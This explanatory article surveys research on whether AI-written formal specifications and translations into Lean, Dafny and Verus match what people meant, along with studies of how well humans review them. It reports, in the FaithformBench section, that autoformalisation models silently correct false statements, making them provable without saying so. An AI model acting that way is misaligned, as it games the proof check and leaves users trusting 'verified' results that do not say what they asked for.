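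SysMoBench, a benchmark of AI-written TLA+ models of real systems, measures how often the models match the code. Those written by leading AI systems scored close to 100 percent for syntax, meaning that the TLA+ tools could read them, but only about 46 percent for conformance, which is whether the model behaves like the program.

In one example, the researchers asked Claude for a model of how the database Etcd implements Raft, a published method for keeping copies of data on several computers in agreement. Claude produced essentially the specification in the appendix of the original Raft paper. This model passed every check but reflected little of Etcd's code, so it would omit any mistakes Etcd's programmers had made in implementing Raft.

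Another example involved ZooKeeper, a system that helps groups of computers coordinate. Its servers vote for a leader and can change their votes. The real program stores the votes in a map, with one entry per server, so a new vote replaces the old one. The AI-written model stored them in a set, which keeps both. Suppose that three servers are voting and a candidate needs two votes. Server 1 votes for A and then switches to B, while server 2 votes for A:

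| | Votes on record | Votes for A |
|---|---|---|
| ZooKeeper's code | server 1: B; server 2: A | 1 |
| AI-written model | server 1: A; server 1: B; server 2: A | 2 |

If the model simply counts the votes in the set, A wins an election that is still undecided in the real system. A model checker could then report a fault that ZooKeeper doesn't have, or miss one that happens only while voting continues. Both versions look reasonable, so a reviewer who read only the model would have no reason to doubt it.

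One way to close this gap is to use a translation program that follows fixed rules, which Tolmach and Klaus prefer to an AI that interprets each program afresh. If a rule is wrong, fixing it corrects every translation that used it, and engineers can prove the translator correct, as they did for CompCert. An easier option, if the model can run, is to feed it and the program the same generated inputs and compare the results. This will often reveal differences, but it can't prove that the two are equivalent. For a design that deliberately leaves out detail, someone has to argue separately that the program only does things the design allows.

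The proofs for Signal and the 123 libraries avoid the problem because their theorems are about the binary rather than an AI's description of the source code, so SysMoBench's 46 percent doesn't cast doubt on them. But when a company announces that AI has proved its software correct, that figure is a reason to ask whether the proof is about the program or about a model of it that an AI wrote.

### Proofs on demand

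The large projects show what AI can prove with a specialised system and weeks of computing, on targets that the researchers chose. Benchmarks give a better idea of how reliably a model can produce a proof for a given specification. By April 2026, models were far less reliable at writing proofs than at writing code that passed tests. The position paper *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* charts results for models from OpenAI's o1 to Claude Opus 4.7, and marks gaps of 75 to 95 percent between how often their code passed tests and how often they could prove it correct.

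A benchmark's specifications can be wrong. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 to audit CLEVER, a benchmark for writing code with proofs in Lean. They found that the reference specifications for 80 of its 161 tasks were arguably wrong, and CLEVER's authors accepted every finding. An agent could fail such a task because no program can meet the specification, or pass it with a program that does the wrong thing. Researchers who specialise in verification wrote these short specifications of small functions, and the proof checker could not identify which ones were wrong.

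## Can AI turn a request into a faithful formal specification?

AI can write specifications much faster than the specialists behind CLEVER, but that is useful only if the specifications match what people meant. To measure how often they do, we need a more precise definition of a faithful specification than "neither too weak nor too strong".

### Two sets of pairs

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal and colleagues describe what a person wants as a relation, which is a set of pairs. Each pair consists of an input and an output that the person would accept for it. Take the person who wants every repeated number removed from a list, and suppose that the order of the result doesn't matter. The set pairs the input `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]` with `[1, 3, 4]` and also with `[4, 3, 1]`, but not with `[1, 2, 3, 4]`. A written specification defines a set too, made up of the pairs it accepts. If M is the set the person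 meant and W is the set in the written specification, the specification is faithful when

W = M

If W contains a pair that M lacks, the specification accepts a wrong output and is too weak. If M contains a pair that W lacks, the specification rejects a right output and is too strong. A specification can be both too weak and too strong. For example, suppose the person wants the original order kept, but the postcondition has the added rule that results must be ascending. For the input `[3, 1, 2, 2]`, it rejects the right answer `[3, 1]` and accepts the wrong answer `[1, 1, 3]`.

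Researchers often call these properties soundness and completeness, but they disagree about which is which. Agarwal and colleagues call a specification sound if it accepts no wrong outputs, while Lahiri calls it sound if it rejects no right ones. A specification that accepts every possible output is therefore sound only by Lahiri's definition. Describing specifications as "too weak" or "too strong" avoids the confusion.

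Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the possible faults with a version of the `FindFirst` task (the first position of k, or −1) in which the array is sorted. The precondition and the postcondition can each go wrong in two ways:

| Fault | Example | Effect on a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition rejects valid inputs | It requires each number to be larger than the one before, which excludes `[10, 20, 20, 20, 30]` | A function that fails on repeated numbers can pass |
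| Precondition admits invalid inputs | It checks only the array's length, which lets in `[3, 2, 3]` | A correct binary search fails, because it relies on a sorted array |
| Postcondition rejects a right answer | It has no case for −1, the right answer for 24 in `[10, 20, 20, 20, 30]` | Every function fails |
| Postcondition admits a wrong answer | It accepts position 3 for 20 in the same array, though the first 20 is at position 1 | A function that returns the last occurrence can pass |

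A stricter postcondition makes a specification stronger, but a stricter precondition makes it weaker, because the program may then do anything with the inputs that the precondition excludes. A reviewer who looks only for missing requirements could overlook this problem, since it comes from an extra requirement.

### Tests written to break programs

Nobody can list every pair in M, so Agarwal and colleagues compare the two sets on a sample. Their benchmark, from May 2026, has 581 tasks based on problems from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. For each task, an AI agent reads the problem and fills in two empty Verus functions, one for the precondition and one for the postcondition. The agent can run the verifier and try its draft on three sample tests, within limits of $2.50 and 75 minutes. The benchmark then checks for all four faults on a much larger hidden set of tests,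 and a single wrong verdict fails the task. The sample and hidden tests together average over 200 per problem.

The evaluator can't run these tests directly because a Verus specification is a logical statement, not a program. It first uses Verus to try to prove that the specification accepts or rejects the test case. If Verus can't prove either, the evaluator translates the specification into ordinary Rust code and runs it. For example, a condition on "every j from 0 to n" becomes a loop. This works only for conditions with a limited range, but that was rarely an obstacle. For at least 86 percent of the problems, at least one model wrote a specification that the evaluator could run and that passed every test.

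The contest's official tests contain only valid inputs and right answers. They can reveal a specification that is too strict but not one that is too loose, since a specification that accepted everything would pass. To catch loose specifications, Agarwal and colleagues use Codeforces "hacks", which are inputs that participants submit during a contest to break a rival's program, even one that has passed the official tests. A faithful precondition must reject any hack that Codeforces rules invalid, and a faithful postcondition must reject any wrong answer that a program gives to a valid hack.

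These wrong answers come from programs that their authors thought were correct, so they are the kind of mistake a specification needs to exclude. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6 percent if only the tests that a specification should accept had counted, but it scored 57.8 percent once the tests that a specification should reject counted too.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 77.8 percent of the tasks, but it failed one time in ten even on the easiest problems. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 51.1 percent. Three open-weight models solved between 21.5 and 25.5 percent, and they often failed because their specifications didn't compile. The spending limit may have lowered the scores of the more expensive models.

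In one task, the program had to split a range of numbers into pairs with no common factor other than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a specification that required only that the two numbers not both be even. It accepted the pair 3 and 6, which are both divisible by 3, and a hack exposed the error. In another task, the program had to choose four sticks that form a rectangle of the best possible shape. The same model's specification required a rectangle but not the best one. A verifier would have approved programs that solve a much easier problem.

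Such failures don't necessarily mean that the model misunderstood the problem. Agarwal and colleagues took 187 problems where each input had only one right output and GPT-5.3-Codex had written a faulty specification. The model wrote correct Python code for 153 of them. The specifications faced a slightly stricter test, because they failed if they accepted an invalid input, while a program can ignore invalid inputs. Still, an agent's ability to write a correct program appears to be poor evidence that its specification is correct. For problems like these, the agent could in principle have copied its algorithm into the specification and required the same answer, but the specification would then have been no simpler to review than the code.

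An AI judge didn't solve the problem either. Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to assess its own specifications, and it approved 49 of the 191 that compiled but failed the tests and rejected 26 of the 336 that passed them. A different model might have judged better, since a model that overlooks a condition when writing a specification may well overlook it again when reviewing it.

The same model was also inconsistent. It attempted all 581 tasks three times and solved 56 to 58 percent each time, but it solved only 34.8 percent every time and 75.6 percent at least once. This suggests a simple check: have a model write several specifications independently and look for an input on which they disagree, since at least one must be wrong about that input. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because all the specifications may share a mistake.

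Contest problems are also unusually well specified. They give the range of every input, define what to do in special cases and include worked examples. Everyday requests such as "remove duplicates" or "refunds within 30 days" leave much more unspecified, so the same models would probably have written faithful specifications for them less often.

### Scoring a specification before the code exists

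Few projects have hundreds of hacks available. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) proposes a method that needs only a few examples with known outputs, and no program. The specification should accept each example. The method then applies mutation testing to the outputs instead of the code. It alters them, for instance by dropping a number from a list or adding one, and counts how many of the altered outputs the specification rejects.

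Lahiri applied it to specifications in Dafny from an earlier study, whose researchers had labelled each one strong, weak or wrong. One task was to find the elements that two lists share. GPT-4 had written a specification that required every number in the result to be in both lists and no number to occur twice in the result. The researchers had labelled it strong.

For the lists `[3, 4, 5, 6]` and `[5, 7, 4, 10]`, the right answer is `[4, 5]`. The specification gives these verdicts:

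| Output | Right answer? | Does the specification accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| `[4, 5]` | yes | yes |
| `[6]` | no | no |
| `[4]` | no | yes |
| `[5]` | no | yes |
| `[]` | no | yes |

The specification requires everything in the result to be a common element, but it doesn't require the result to include every common element. An empty list satisfies it for any two lists, so a verifier would approve a function that always returns an empty list. Lahiri's method gave the specification a score of 0.6, meaning that the specification rejected 60 percent of the altered outputs. Replacing "if" with "if and only if" fixes it, which in Dafny means changing `==>` to `<==>`. People who knew Dafny well had missed this one-character difference.

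The method could handle 64 of the study's 153 specifications, and its scores mostly agreed with the researchers' labels. But it found two more specifications that they had wrongly labelled strong. One, for the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, only required the result to be at least as large as every difference, so an answer of a billion would satisfy it for most lists. The method also found mistakes in the examples, such as one that gave the cube of 5 as 25.

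One task was Lahiri's request to remove duplicates, meaning every number that appears more than once. GPT-4's specification instead required one copy of each number to be kept. It failed the method's first check because it rejected the expected answers. A few examples can therefore catch a misreading of the request, provided they come from someone who knows what it means.

A high score is less informative than a low one. For example, when the expected answer is `[1, 3, 4]`, the postcondition for `remove_duplicates` from the start of this account rejects `[1, 3]`, because 4 is missing, and `[1, 3, 4, 7]`, because 7 was never in the list. It would therefore score close to 1. But it also accepts `[4, 1, 1, 3]`. Alterations that only drop a number or add a random one will seldom reveal that the postcondition allows repeats and will never reveal that it ignores order. Random changes often don't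 resemble the mistakes that people and AI systems really make. In the 2026 research agenda, Lahiri notes that altered outputs should resemble those mistakes.

If a program already exists, researchers can instead compare the specification with recordings of the program's behaviour, as SysMoBench does. A specification that matches the program perfectly will also include any bugs the program has. *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (2026), a case study on that benchmark, found that how well the specifications matched depended more on the contract they had to follow than on the language they were written in.

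### One piece at a time

Lahiri recounts a 2024 study that gave early evidence that AI could write useful specifications. Language models wrote postconditions for Java methods from plain English descriptions. The postconditions caught only one in eight of the bugs in Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from large open-source projects, but these included some that Daikon, an established tool for detecting invariants, had missed. This showed that the models had captured something about what the methods were meant to do.

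Lee and Heo (2026), in *Expecto*, argue that asking a model for a complete specification in one go is part of the problem. Their system works from the top down. One of their examples is a contest problem about a rectangular depot with walls in some of its cells. A bomb destroys all the walls in its row and column, and the program must determine whether a single bomb can destroy every wall. The model first writes only the outline of the specification. If the answer is yes, the position the program gives must be valid and a bomb there must destroy all the walls. If the answer is no, there must be no valid position where a bomb would destroy all the walls. "Valid" and "destroys all the walls" are still English descriptions at this point, and the model defines them one by one in later steps.

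The system can find mistakes before the specification is complete. Suppose the model defines a valid position by counting rows and columns from 0, as programmers usually do. In the problem, numbering starts at 1, and the example has a single-cell depot with a bomb at position (1, 1), which is outside the depot under the model's definition. An SMT solver confirms that the outline can't accept the example, however the model later defines "destroys all the walls". The system then asks the model to correct only the definition of a valid position.

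On HumanEval+, a set of 164 basic programming problems, Expecto wrote 103 specifications that Lee and Heo counted as correct. The 2024 method wrote 86 with the better of its two prompts. On 127 harder contest problems, Expecto wrote 59 and the 2024 method wrote 24. Across the two sets, 93 of Expecto's 129 failures were specifications that accepted every right answer but also too many wrong ones. The 2024 method often produced such specifications too. For a problem about whether two squares overlap, its specification required only that the answer be "YES" or "NO".

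Lee and Heo used a lenient standard, counting a specification as correct if it accepted all the right answers and rejected more than half of the wrong ones. They also made the wrong answers by shuffling right answers among the inputs, so most were probably easier to reject than a competitor's nearly correct answer. The lenient threshold is less of a concern because they report that Expecto's results stayed fairly stable when they required it to reject every wrong answer.

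Three worked examples per problem helped, especially on the harder set, where Expecto's total fell from 59 to 40 without them. Three examples are not much to ask of a person who wants a program, and they seem to help more than another round of internal consistency checks, which had raised the total only from 35 to 40.

The results on real software were much worse. Lee and Heo tested 501 Java methods from Defects4J and counted a specification as correct if it accepted the behaviour in all the passing tests and also exposed the bug. Expecto succeeded for 42 methods, compared with 6 and 14 for the two versions of the 2024 method. Another 401 of its specifications were compatible with the passing tests but missed the bug. These figures count methods, while the earlier one-in-eight figure counts bugs, so they don't show that the 2024 method got worse. Expecto ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model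 that was already dated, and a current model would probably do better. But much of what a method in a large project should do isn't written in the comment above it, and a stronger model would still lack that information.

### True for the wrong reason

Mathematicians face a similar translation problem, known as autoformalisation, when they use AI to turn ordinary mathematical prose into Lean. A proof checker can help test the translation, because a translation can't be faithful if it is false and the original statement is true, or the other way round.

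In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) built a test on this idea. They collected 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that people had checked, and had GPT-5.2 alter each one slightly to make it false. A panel of AI judges found that 97.8 percent of the alterations had worked. Eight AI systems translated both versions into Lean, and another AI system tried to prove or disprove each translation. A faithful translation of a false step should be false. If it was provable, the translator had corrected the mistake without reporting it. The paper calls this silent correction.

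One of their examples starts from 3^x = 5. The original step has the number 45 where the altered step has 51. The numbers fit a calculation such as

3^(x+2) = 9 × 3^x = 9 × 5 = 45

so a conclusion of 51 would be false. Kimina, a model trained for autoformalisation, translated the original step correctly, with x as a real number (about 1.46). For the altered step, it made x a natural number instead. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, since 3^1 is 3 and 3^2 is 9. The theorem therefore makes a claim about numbers that don't exist, and in logic every such claim is true. Lean would accept a proof that the answer is 51, or 52, or anything else.

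A program specification is vacuous if no input satisfies its precondition. For example, a precondition might require an array to have exactly one element and its first and last elements to differ. A verifier would then approve any code. This fault is fairly easy to detect, because a solver can search for an input that satisfies the precondition and flag the specification if none exists. Expecto similarly checks for specifications that are contradictory or trivially true. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes automatic checks for vacuous and false statements in Lean benchmarks, but cautions that detecting many defects requires an understanding of meaning that current tools lack.

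A statement can also be trivially true without being vacuous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a theorem that every continuous function on a compact set has a maximum, meaning that there is a point where the function is at least as large as it is at every other point. Swapping the order of "there is" and "for every" turns this into the statement that, for every point, there is a point where the function is at least as large. That is true of any function, because the two points can be the same. Lean accepts both versions as well-formed, and the trivial one is much easier to prove.

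All four specialised translators in FaithformBench often corrected mistakes silently. Goedel, which was best at translating true steps, generally did this most often. Cornish and colleagues suggest that the silent corrections are a side effect of training models to produce Lean statements with proofs, which rewards statements that can be proved. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made silent corrections much less often.

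Silent correction would be harmful in software because people ask for impossible things, such as a compressor that preserves all data and shortens every file. No program could meet a faithful specification of that request, and the failure to find a proof would eventually show the person that it was impossible. If the model quietly relaxed the requirement so that a proof was possible, the person would receive a verified compressor and still believe that it shortens every file.

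The method can't detect a translation that changes what a step means but not whether it is true. Cornish and colleagues point out that a system could get a perfect score by translating every true step as 0 = 0 and every false step as 0 = 1. A good score is therefore weaker evidence than a bad one, as with Lahiri's method.

### What newer models can do

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had eight AI systems translate 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean. The best was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search Lean's library and read the compiler's error messages. Its translations compiled in 87.2 percent of cases, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7 percent of the 227 as faithful. Human reviewers examined all 67 translations that compiled but that the judges rejected, and confirmed that 54 of them, nearly a quarter of the 227,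 had the wrong meaning.

One error involved the textbook's claim that a set of matrices must contain the identity matrix if it contains the product of any two of its members and the inverse of each. The agent's translation looks right unless the reader knows a convention that isn't visible in the statement. Lean's library defines the "inverse" of a matrix that has none as the zero matrix. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the translation but doesn't contain the identity. Three human reviewers gave the translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

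The compiler's error messages were the agent's most useful tool, but they helped more with getting statements to compile than with making them faithful. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 statements that compiled, of which the judges accepted 45. With the error messages alone, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. The judges found nearly half of the additional statements unfaithful. When the agent could see the messages, the judges accepted 82.9 percent of the results from runs of one or two steps, but 11.5 percent from runs of 19 to 24, so a long run was a warning sign. Hard statements take longer, but an agent may also drift away from the meaning as it keeps changing a statement to get it to compile.

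In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. With one attempt and no tools, GPT-6 Astra produced statements that compiled in 94.3 percent of cases, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 96.0 percent. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83 percent of the statements from each, compared with 21 percent for its own single attempts. It rejected 54 translations that had compiled, but two newer models reviewed these more closely and classed only 4 as translation errors. They attributed most of the others to mistakes by the judge, and the rest wholly or partly to flaws in the textbook statements. On these numbers, more than 90 percent of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 may be faithful.

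That estimate is somewhat uncertain, partly because Opus 5.5 carried out the first stage of the review and so assessed its own work. In an earlier comparison with human reviewers, the review had missed about one error in six. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. Even so, the improvement over GPT-5.2 is too large for these problems to explain fully, so the scores from early 2026 are a poor guide to what current models can do with a clear statement.

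As models improve, an AI judge of fixed quality becomes less useful. Let e be the share of translations that are wrong, f the share of right ones that the judge rejects, and m the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The share of its rejections that are real errors is

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

Suppose the judge accepts 10 percent of wrong translations and rejects 10 percent of correct ones. If 300 of 1,000 translations are wrong, it rejects 270 of those and 70 correct ones, so 79 percent of its rejections are real errors. If only 10 are wrong, it rejects 9 of those and 99 correct ones, so only 8 percent of its rejections are real errors. A person who checked every rejected specification would then spend most of the time on false alarms, and might reasonably stop checking.

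Provers offer a stricter test. If a reliable formal version of a statement exists, a prover can check whether a new version is equivalent by trying to prove that each implies the other. However, provers often fail to find such proofs. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 183 pairs of translations that the judges had accepted, and the prover confirmed that 113 were equivalent. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) replaces the single reference version with a set of auxiliary theorems and checks implications in both directions. Its verdicts agreed with those of experts in 98.8 percent of cases. Somebody still has to supply the right theorems, which is practical for a benchmark but harder for a program that nobody has specified before.

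For some statements, there is no single right verdict on whether a translation is faithful. The theorem about continuous functions is false if the set is empty, and the usual English wording doesn't exclude that case. The translation that *The Faithfulness Gap* counts as faithful requires the set to be non-empty, but a literal translation would not. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) describes a collection of translations that four experts spent about eight person-months annotating. One part consists of cases where the verdict depends on how one reads the text, and tests whether evaluators notice that they need more context.

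In mathematics, the missing context is usually elsewhere in the textbook. For a rule like "refunds within 30 days", only the shop's owner can supply the missing context, for instance by approving or rejecting a refund on day 30.

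## Can people tell whether a specification says what they meant?

Validation ultimately depends on a person's judgement. The shop's owner can easily approve or reject a refund on day 30, but it is much less clear that people can tell whether a page of logic describes what they want in every case. If they approve wrong specifications almost as often as right ones, a proof that the code meets an approved specification is weak evidence that the program does what they want.

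### Reading formulas

Researchers have often assumed that people can understand formal specifications. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers that described temporal logic specifications as interpretable, or something similar. None reported an experiment in which people other than the authors had to interpret the specifications.

Temporal logic describes how things change over time. Siu and colleagues tested signal temporal logic, which also sets time limits. For example, F[0,20] in front of a condition means it holds at some moment between times 0 and 20, and G[0,20] means it holds throughout. They recruited 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, and showed each 30 positions in a game of capture the flag. To win, the blue team's robots had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into a red robot. Each position came with a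 specification, and participants had to say whether every plan that satisfied it would win, some plan could satisfy it and still lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

A made-up specification shows why this is hard. Suppose that a blue robot starts at home and the specification is

F[0,20] (robot at flag) and F[0,20] (robot at home)

The robot is already at home at time 0, so a plan in which it goes to the flag and stays there satisfies the formula but loses. Most readers will probably picture the robot fetching the flag and returning, which also satisfies the formula. Siu and colleagues suspect that participants often looked for a single winning plan instead of considering all possible plans.

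On average, participants answered 45 percent of the questions correctly. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 percent. Participants tended to answer "valid", and were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose.

Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but their accuracy didn't differ significantly between the formats, so unfamiliar symbols don't seem to have been the main obstacle. Participants familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but their scores varied widely, and they were highly confident whether they were right or wrong.

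Everyone was new to the task, and a mistake cost them 67 cents, so the 45 percent isn't an estimate of how engineers would do on their own systems. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tested whether active learning, a standard teaching method, would help, both with and without feedback. Neither version made a significant difference to participants' scores, which averaged 65 percent.

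Some of the trouble comes from logical words that look like English ones. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students and researchers about linear temporal logic. In this logic, "Red until Green", where Red and Green are lights on a panel, means that Green eventually comes on and Red stays on until then. Half of the students in a class of 57 showed signs of thinking that Red could stay on forever without Green ever coming on. Others thought that Red had to go off when Green came on. The obvious translation, "Red is on until Green is on", fits all three readings.

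People made fewer mistakes translating formulas into English than writing them. Researchers who took part got 15 percent of the translations into English wrong and 28 percent of the translations into logic. Students got 23 to 24 percent and 47 percent wrong, respectively. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants AI to write specifications and people to review them. The error rates probably don't carry over to ordinary specifications, because Greenman and colleagues picked questions that had confused earlier students. However, the formulas were only one line long and the participating researchers had all seen the logic before, which probably made the task easier.

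### Reading Python

Programmers have similar trouble in a language they already know, so notation can't be the whole explanation. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. Each saw ten short functions with a description and a postcondition written by an AI model, and judged whether the postcondition fitted the function. They recognised 74 percent of the correct postconditions but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

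The widest gap came on a familiar task, returning the sorted elements that two lists share, each listed once. Slightly rewritten, the correct postcondition was:

```
assert result == sorted(set(result))
for x in result:
    assert x in a and x in b
```

and the incorrect one was:

```
assert result == sorted(
    [x for x in a if x in b and result.count(x) == 1])
```

For the lists `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, the right answer is `[1]`. The incorrect postcondition rejects it because 1 appears twice in the first list, so the postcondition requires `[1, 1]`. Only 10 percent of the programmers who saw this postcondition noticed that it was wrong, while 92 percent of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

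The "correct" version is also faulty, because an empty result satisfies it for any two lists. Experts overlooked the same fault in the Dafny specification for this task. Kaufman and Murali counted a postcondition as incorrect only if it was too strong, and measured weakness separately by asking participants how completely the postcondition described the function. These ratings had a correlation of 0.18 with the share of bugs that the postcondition could detect. Kaufman and Murali take this as a sign that developers can tell stronger specifications from weaker ones, but such a small correlation gives little reason to rely on developers to notice weak specifications, which are the more dangerous kind of fault.

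Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 postconditions, 100 of which are too strong. Reviewers who perform like these programmers would approve 666 of the 900 good ones and 51 of the 100 bad ones. About 7 percent of the approved postconditions would be wrong, compared with 10 percent before the review, and the reviewers would have sent back 234 good ones. Reviewers might approve an even larger share if they expect few errors, since only a tenth of the postconditions in this example are wrong, compared with half in the experiment.

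Plain-English comments didn't help, even when they matched the postcondition exactly. Comments that left out one of its conditions made people less accurate than exact comments did, and more confident than having no comment did. Experience with Python or with writing assertions made no detectable difference either.

Kaufman and Murali then listened to ten developers think aloud. They often compared the postcondition with the description clause by clause, which works if a clause is missing but less well if two clauses interact, as in the `[1, 1, 2]` example. When the developers worked through inputs that might break a postcondition, it was usually to confirm a suspicion they already had. In the main experiment, people who rejected a wrong postcondition spent an average of 123 seconds on it, while those who accepted it spent 97 seconds.

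These results also make user ratings hard to interpret. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students trained in a specification language for C rated AI-written specifications about as highly as the reference ones. The ratings show that the specifications looked good to the students, but the incorrect postcondition for shared elements evidently looked good too.

### Asking about one case at a time

People may find it easier to show what they want than to state it as a rule. In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025), people who specified how to arrange objects tended to disagree that their specification captured what they intended. Their demonstrations reflected the intended rules more reliably.

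TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped to develop, asks people about concrete cases. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, explain how it chooses them. A language model writes many versions of the requested function and many possible tests. TiCoder runs every test on every version and looks for tests that divide the versions evenly. If p versions pass a test and q fail it, the test's score is

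min(p, q) / max(p, q)

The score is 1 for an even split and 0 if all the versions agree. TiCoder shows the user the test with the highest score and asks whether it is right. It then discards every version that contradicts the answer.

Lahiri gives an example with the request "Find the shared elements from two lists." Suppose that the model has written three versions of the function. One returns each shared element once in ascending order, another returns each once in the order of the first list, and another keeps repeats:

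| Input lists | Once, sorted | Once, original order | Repeats kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[1, 2, 3]`, `[2, 3, 4]` | `[2, 3]` | `[2, 3]` | `[2, 3]` |
| `[1, 2, 2]`, `[2, 2, 3]` | `[2]` | `[2]` | `[2, 2]` |
| `[3, 1]`, `[1, 3]` | `[1, 3]` | `[3, 1]` | `[3, 1]` |

In Lahiri's dialogue, the user first confirms that `[1, 2, 3]` and `[2, 3, 4]` should give `[2, 3]`. With these three versions, that test scores 0 and the answer eliminates none of them. The user then rejects a test in which `[1, 2, 2]` and `[2, 2, 3]` give `[2, 2]`. This test scores 1/2, and the answer eliminates the version that keeps repeats. The remaining two versions disagree about `[3, 1]` and `[1, 3]`, so a test with those lists would score 1 and settle the order.

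The "no" rules out only `[2, 2]`, but Lahiri concludes from it that the user wants each shared element once. Someone who wanted to ignore every element that occurs more than once in a list would also say no, because they would expect an empty result here. Another variant of TiCoder avoids this ambiguity by asking the user for the correct output.

A more serious limit is that the questions come from disagreements between versions. If the model had written ten versions of the refund function and all used `<`, the test for day 30 would score 0, and the shop's owner would probably never see that test.

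Fakhoury and colleagues tried the approach on 15 people. Lahiri calls them professional developers, but the original study lists nine from academia and six from industry. Each did three small programming tasks, which involved deciding which of GPT-3.5's suggestions, if any, was correct. The full set always had one correct suggestion and four wrong ones. Participants did one task with no help, one after marking two tests as right or wrong, and one after filling in the outputs of two tests. In the last two cases, the system removed the suggestions that contradicted their answers.

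Without help, people were right 40 percent of the time. Marking tests raised this to 84 percent, a statistically significant difference, and reduced the mental effort they reported without taking significantly longer. Filling in outputs gave 64 percent, which was not significantly better than no help.

With 15 people, the rise from 40 to 84 percent amounts to six or seven more right answers. This is reasonable evidence that such questions help with small functions, but the size of the effect could be quite different in another group. Some of the gain came from having fewer suggestions left to choose from. The researchers also selected the tests in advance so that each would catch at least one wrong suggestion, which a working system can't guarantee.

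One of the tasks was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For `[1, 2, 4, 6]`, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw the test with 0 filled in said it was right, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have approved a test with 3 filled in. A yes-or-no question is easier, but seeing a plausible wrong answer may influence the person. If the person gets it wrong, TiCoder discards the correct versions of the program.

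### Translating the specification back into English

AI can instead look for the mismatch and bring it to a person. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this in two steps. One model translates the formal specification into plain English without seeing the original request. Another model then compares the translation with the request and decides whether they express the same guarantee.

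In one of their examples, the request is to remove the front element of an array. The Dafny postcondition says:

`a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]`

In Dafny, this range starts at position 0 and stops before the last position. The first model writes that the result contains all elements except the last, and the second model reports that the request was about the front element. A model that had seen the request might have described the postcondition as removing the front element, to match the request.

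The company Midspiral announced the tool in February 2026. Socket's *claimcheck* page, which reproduces the developers' documentation, describes an early test in which the tool judged 36 pairs of requirements and formal statements, eight of them deliberately faulty. Over three runs, the tool was right in 96 percent of cases, compared with 86 percent for a single prompt that covered both steps and 69 percent for Claude Code.

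The advantage was smaller on the 3,234 pairs that Amster and colleagues later assembled in Dafny, Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. They scored each method by averaging the share of right specifications it accepted and the share of wrong ones it rejected. The tool scored between 88 and 93 percent, depending on the language. A single call given both texts scored 80 to 84 percent, or 83 to 89 percent when it was also given a list of differences to ignore and errors to look for. In a variant where the judge was also given the formal text, the advantage almost disappeared with the strongest judge.

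Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. On Lean, claimcheck rejected only 88 percent of wrong statements, compared with 96 percent for the better single call, but it accepted many more right ones. If 100 of 1,000 statements were wrong, claimcheck would miss about 12 of them and flag roughly 115 right ones, while the single call would miss about 4 and flag roughly 265. A team with little time for review may prefer claimcheck, but one proving a security protocol might accept the single call's extra false alarms.

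The benchmark is also easier than it looks in Isabelle and Rocq, where most of the wrong statements are negations of the right one (285 of 310 in Isabelle and 185 of 223 in Rocq). Subtler errors are more common in the Dafny and Lean parts.

Round-trip checks like this can miss errors. The translation back into English may be too vague to show how the formula differs from what the person meant. If someone asks for a red light to stay on until a green one comes on, and the first model translates the formula as "Red is on until Green is on", the two texts match whether or not the person expects Green to come on eventually. The first model may also mistranslate a wrong formula and happen to reproduce the original request.

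Some methods also translate the English back into logic and have a solver compare the two formulas. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) treats agreement between them as necessary but not sufficient.

Comparing a formal specification with the request cannot reveal a fault in the request itself. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) reports that all 64 requirements for a dialysis machine passed a round trip, although solver checks on the formal versions revealed defects in the requirements. Similarly, if the shop's owner asks for refunds "within 30 days" and forgets about goods returned by post, the formal version can match the request and also leave out postal returns.

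### Auditing a thousand lines of Lean

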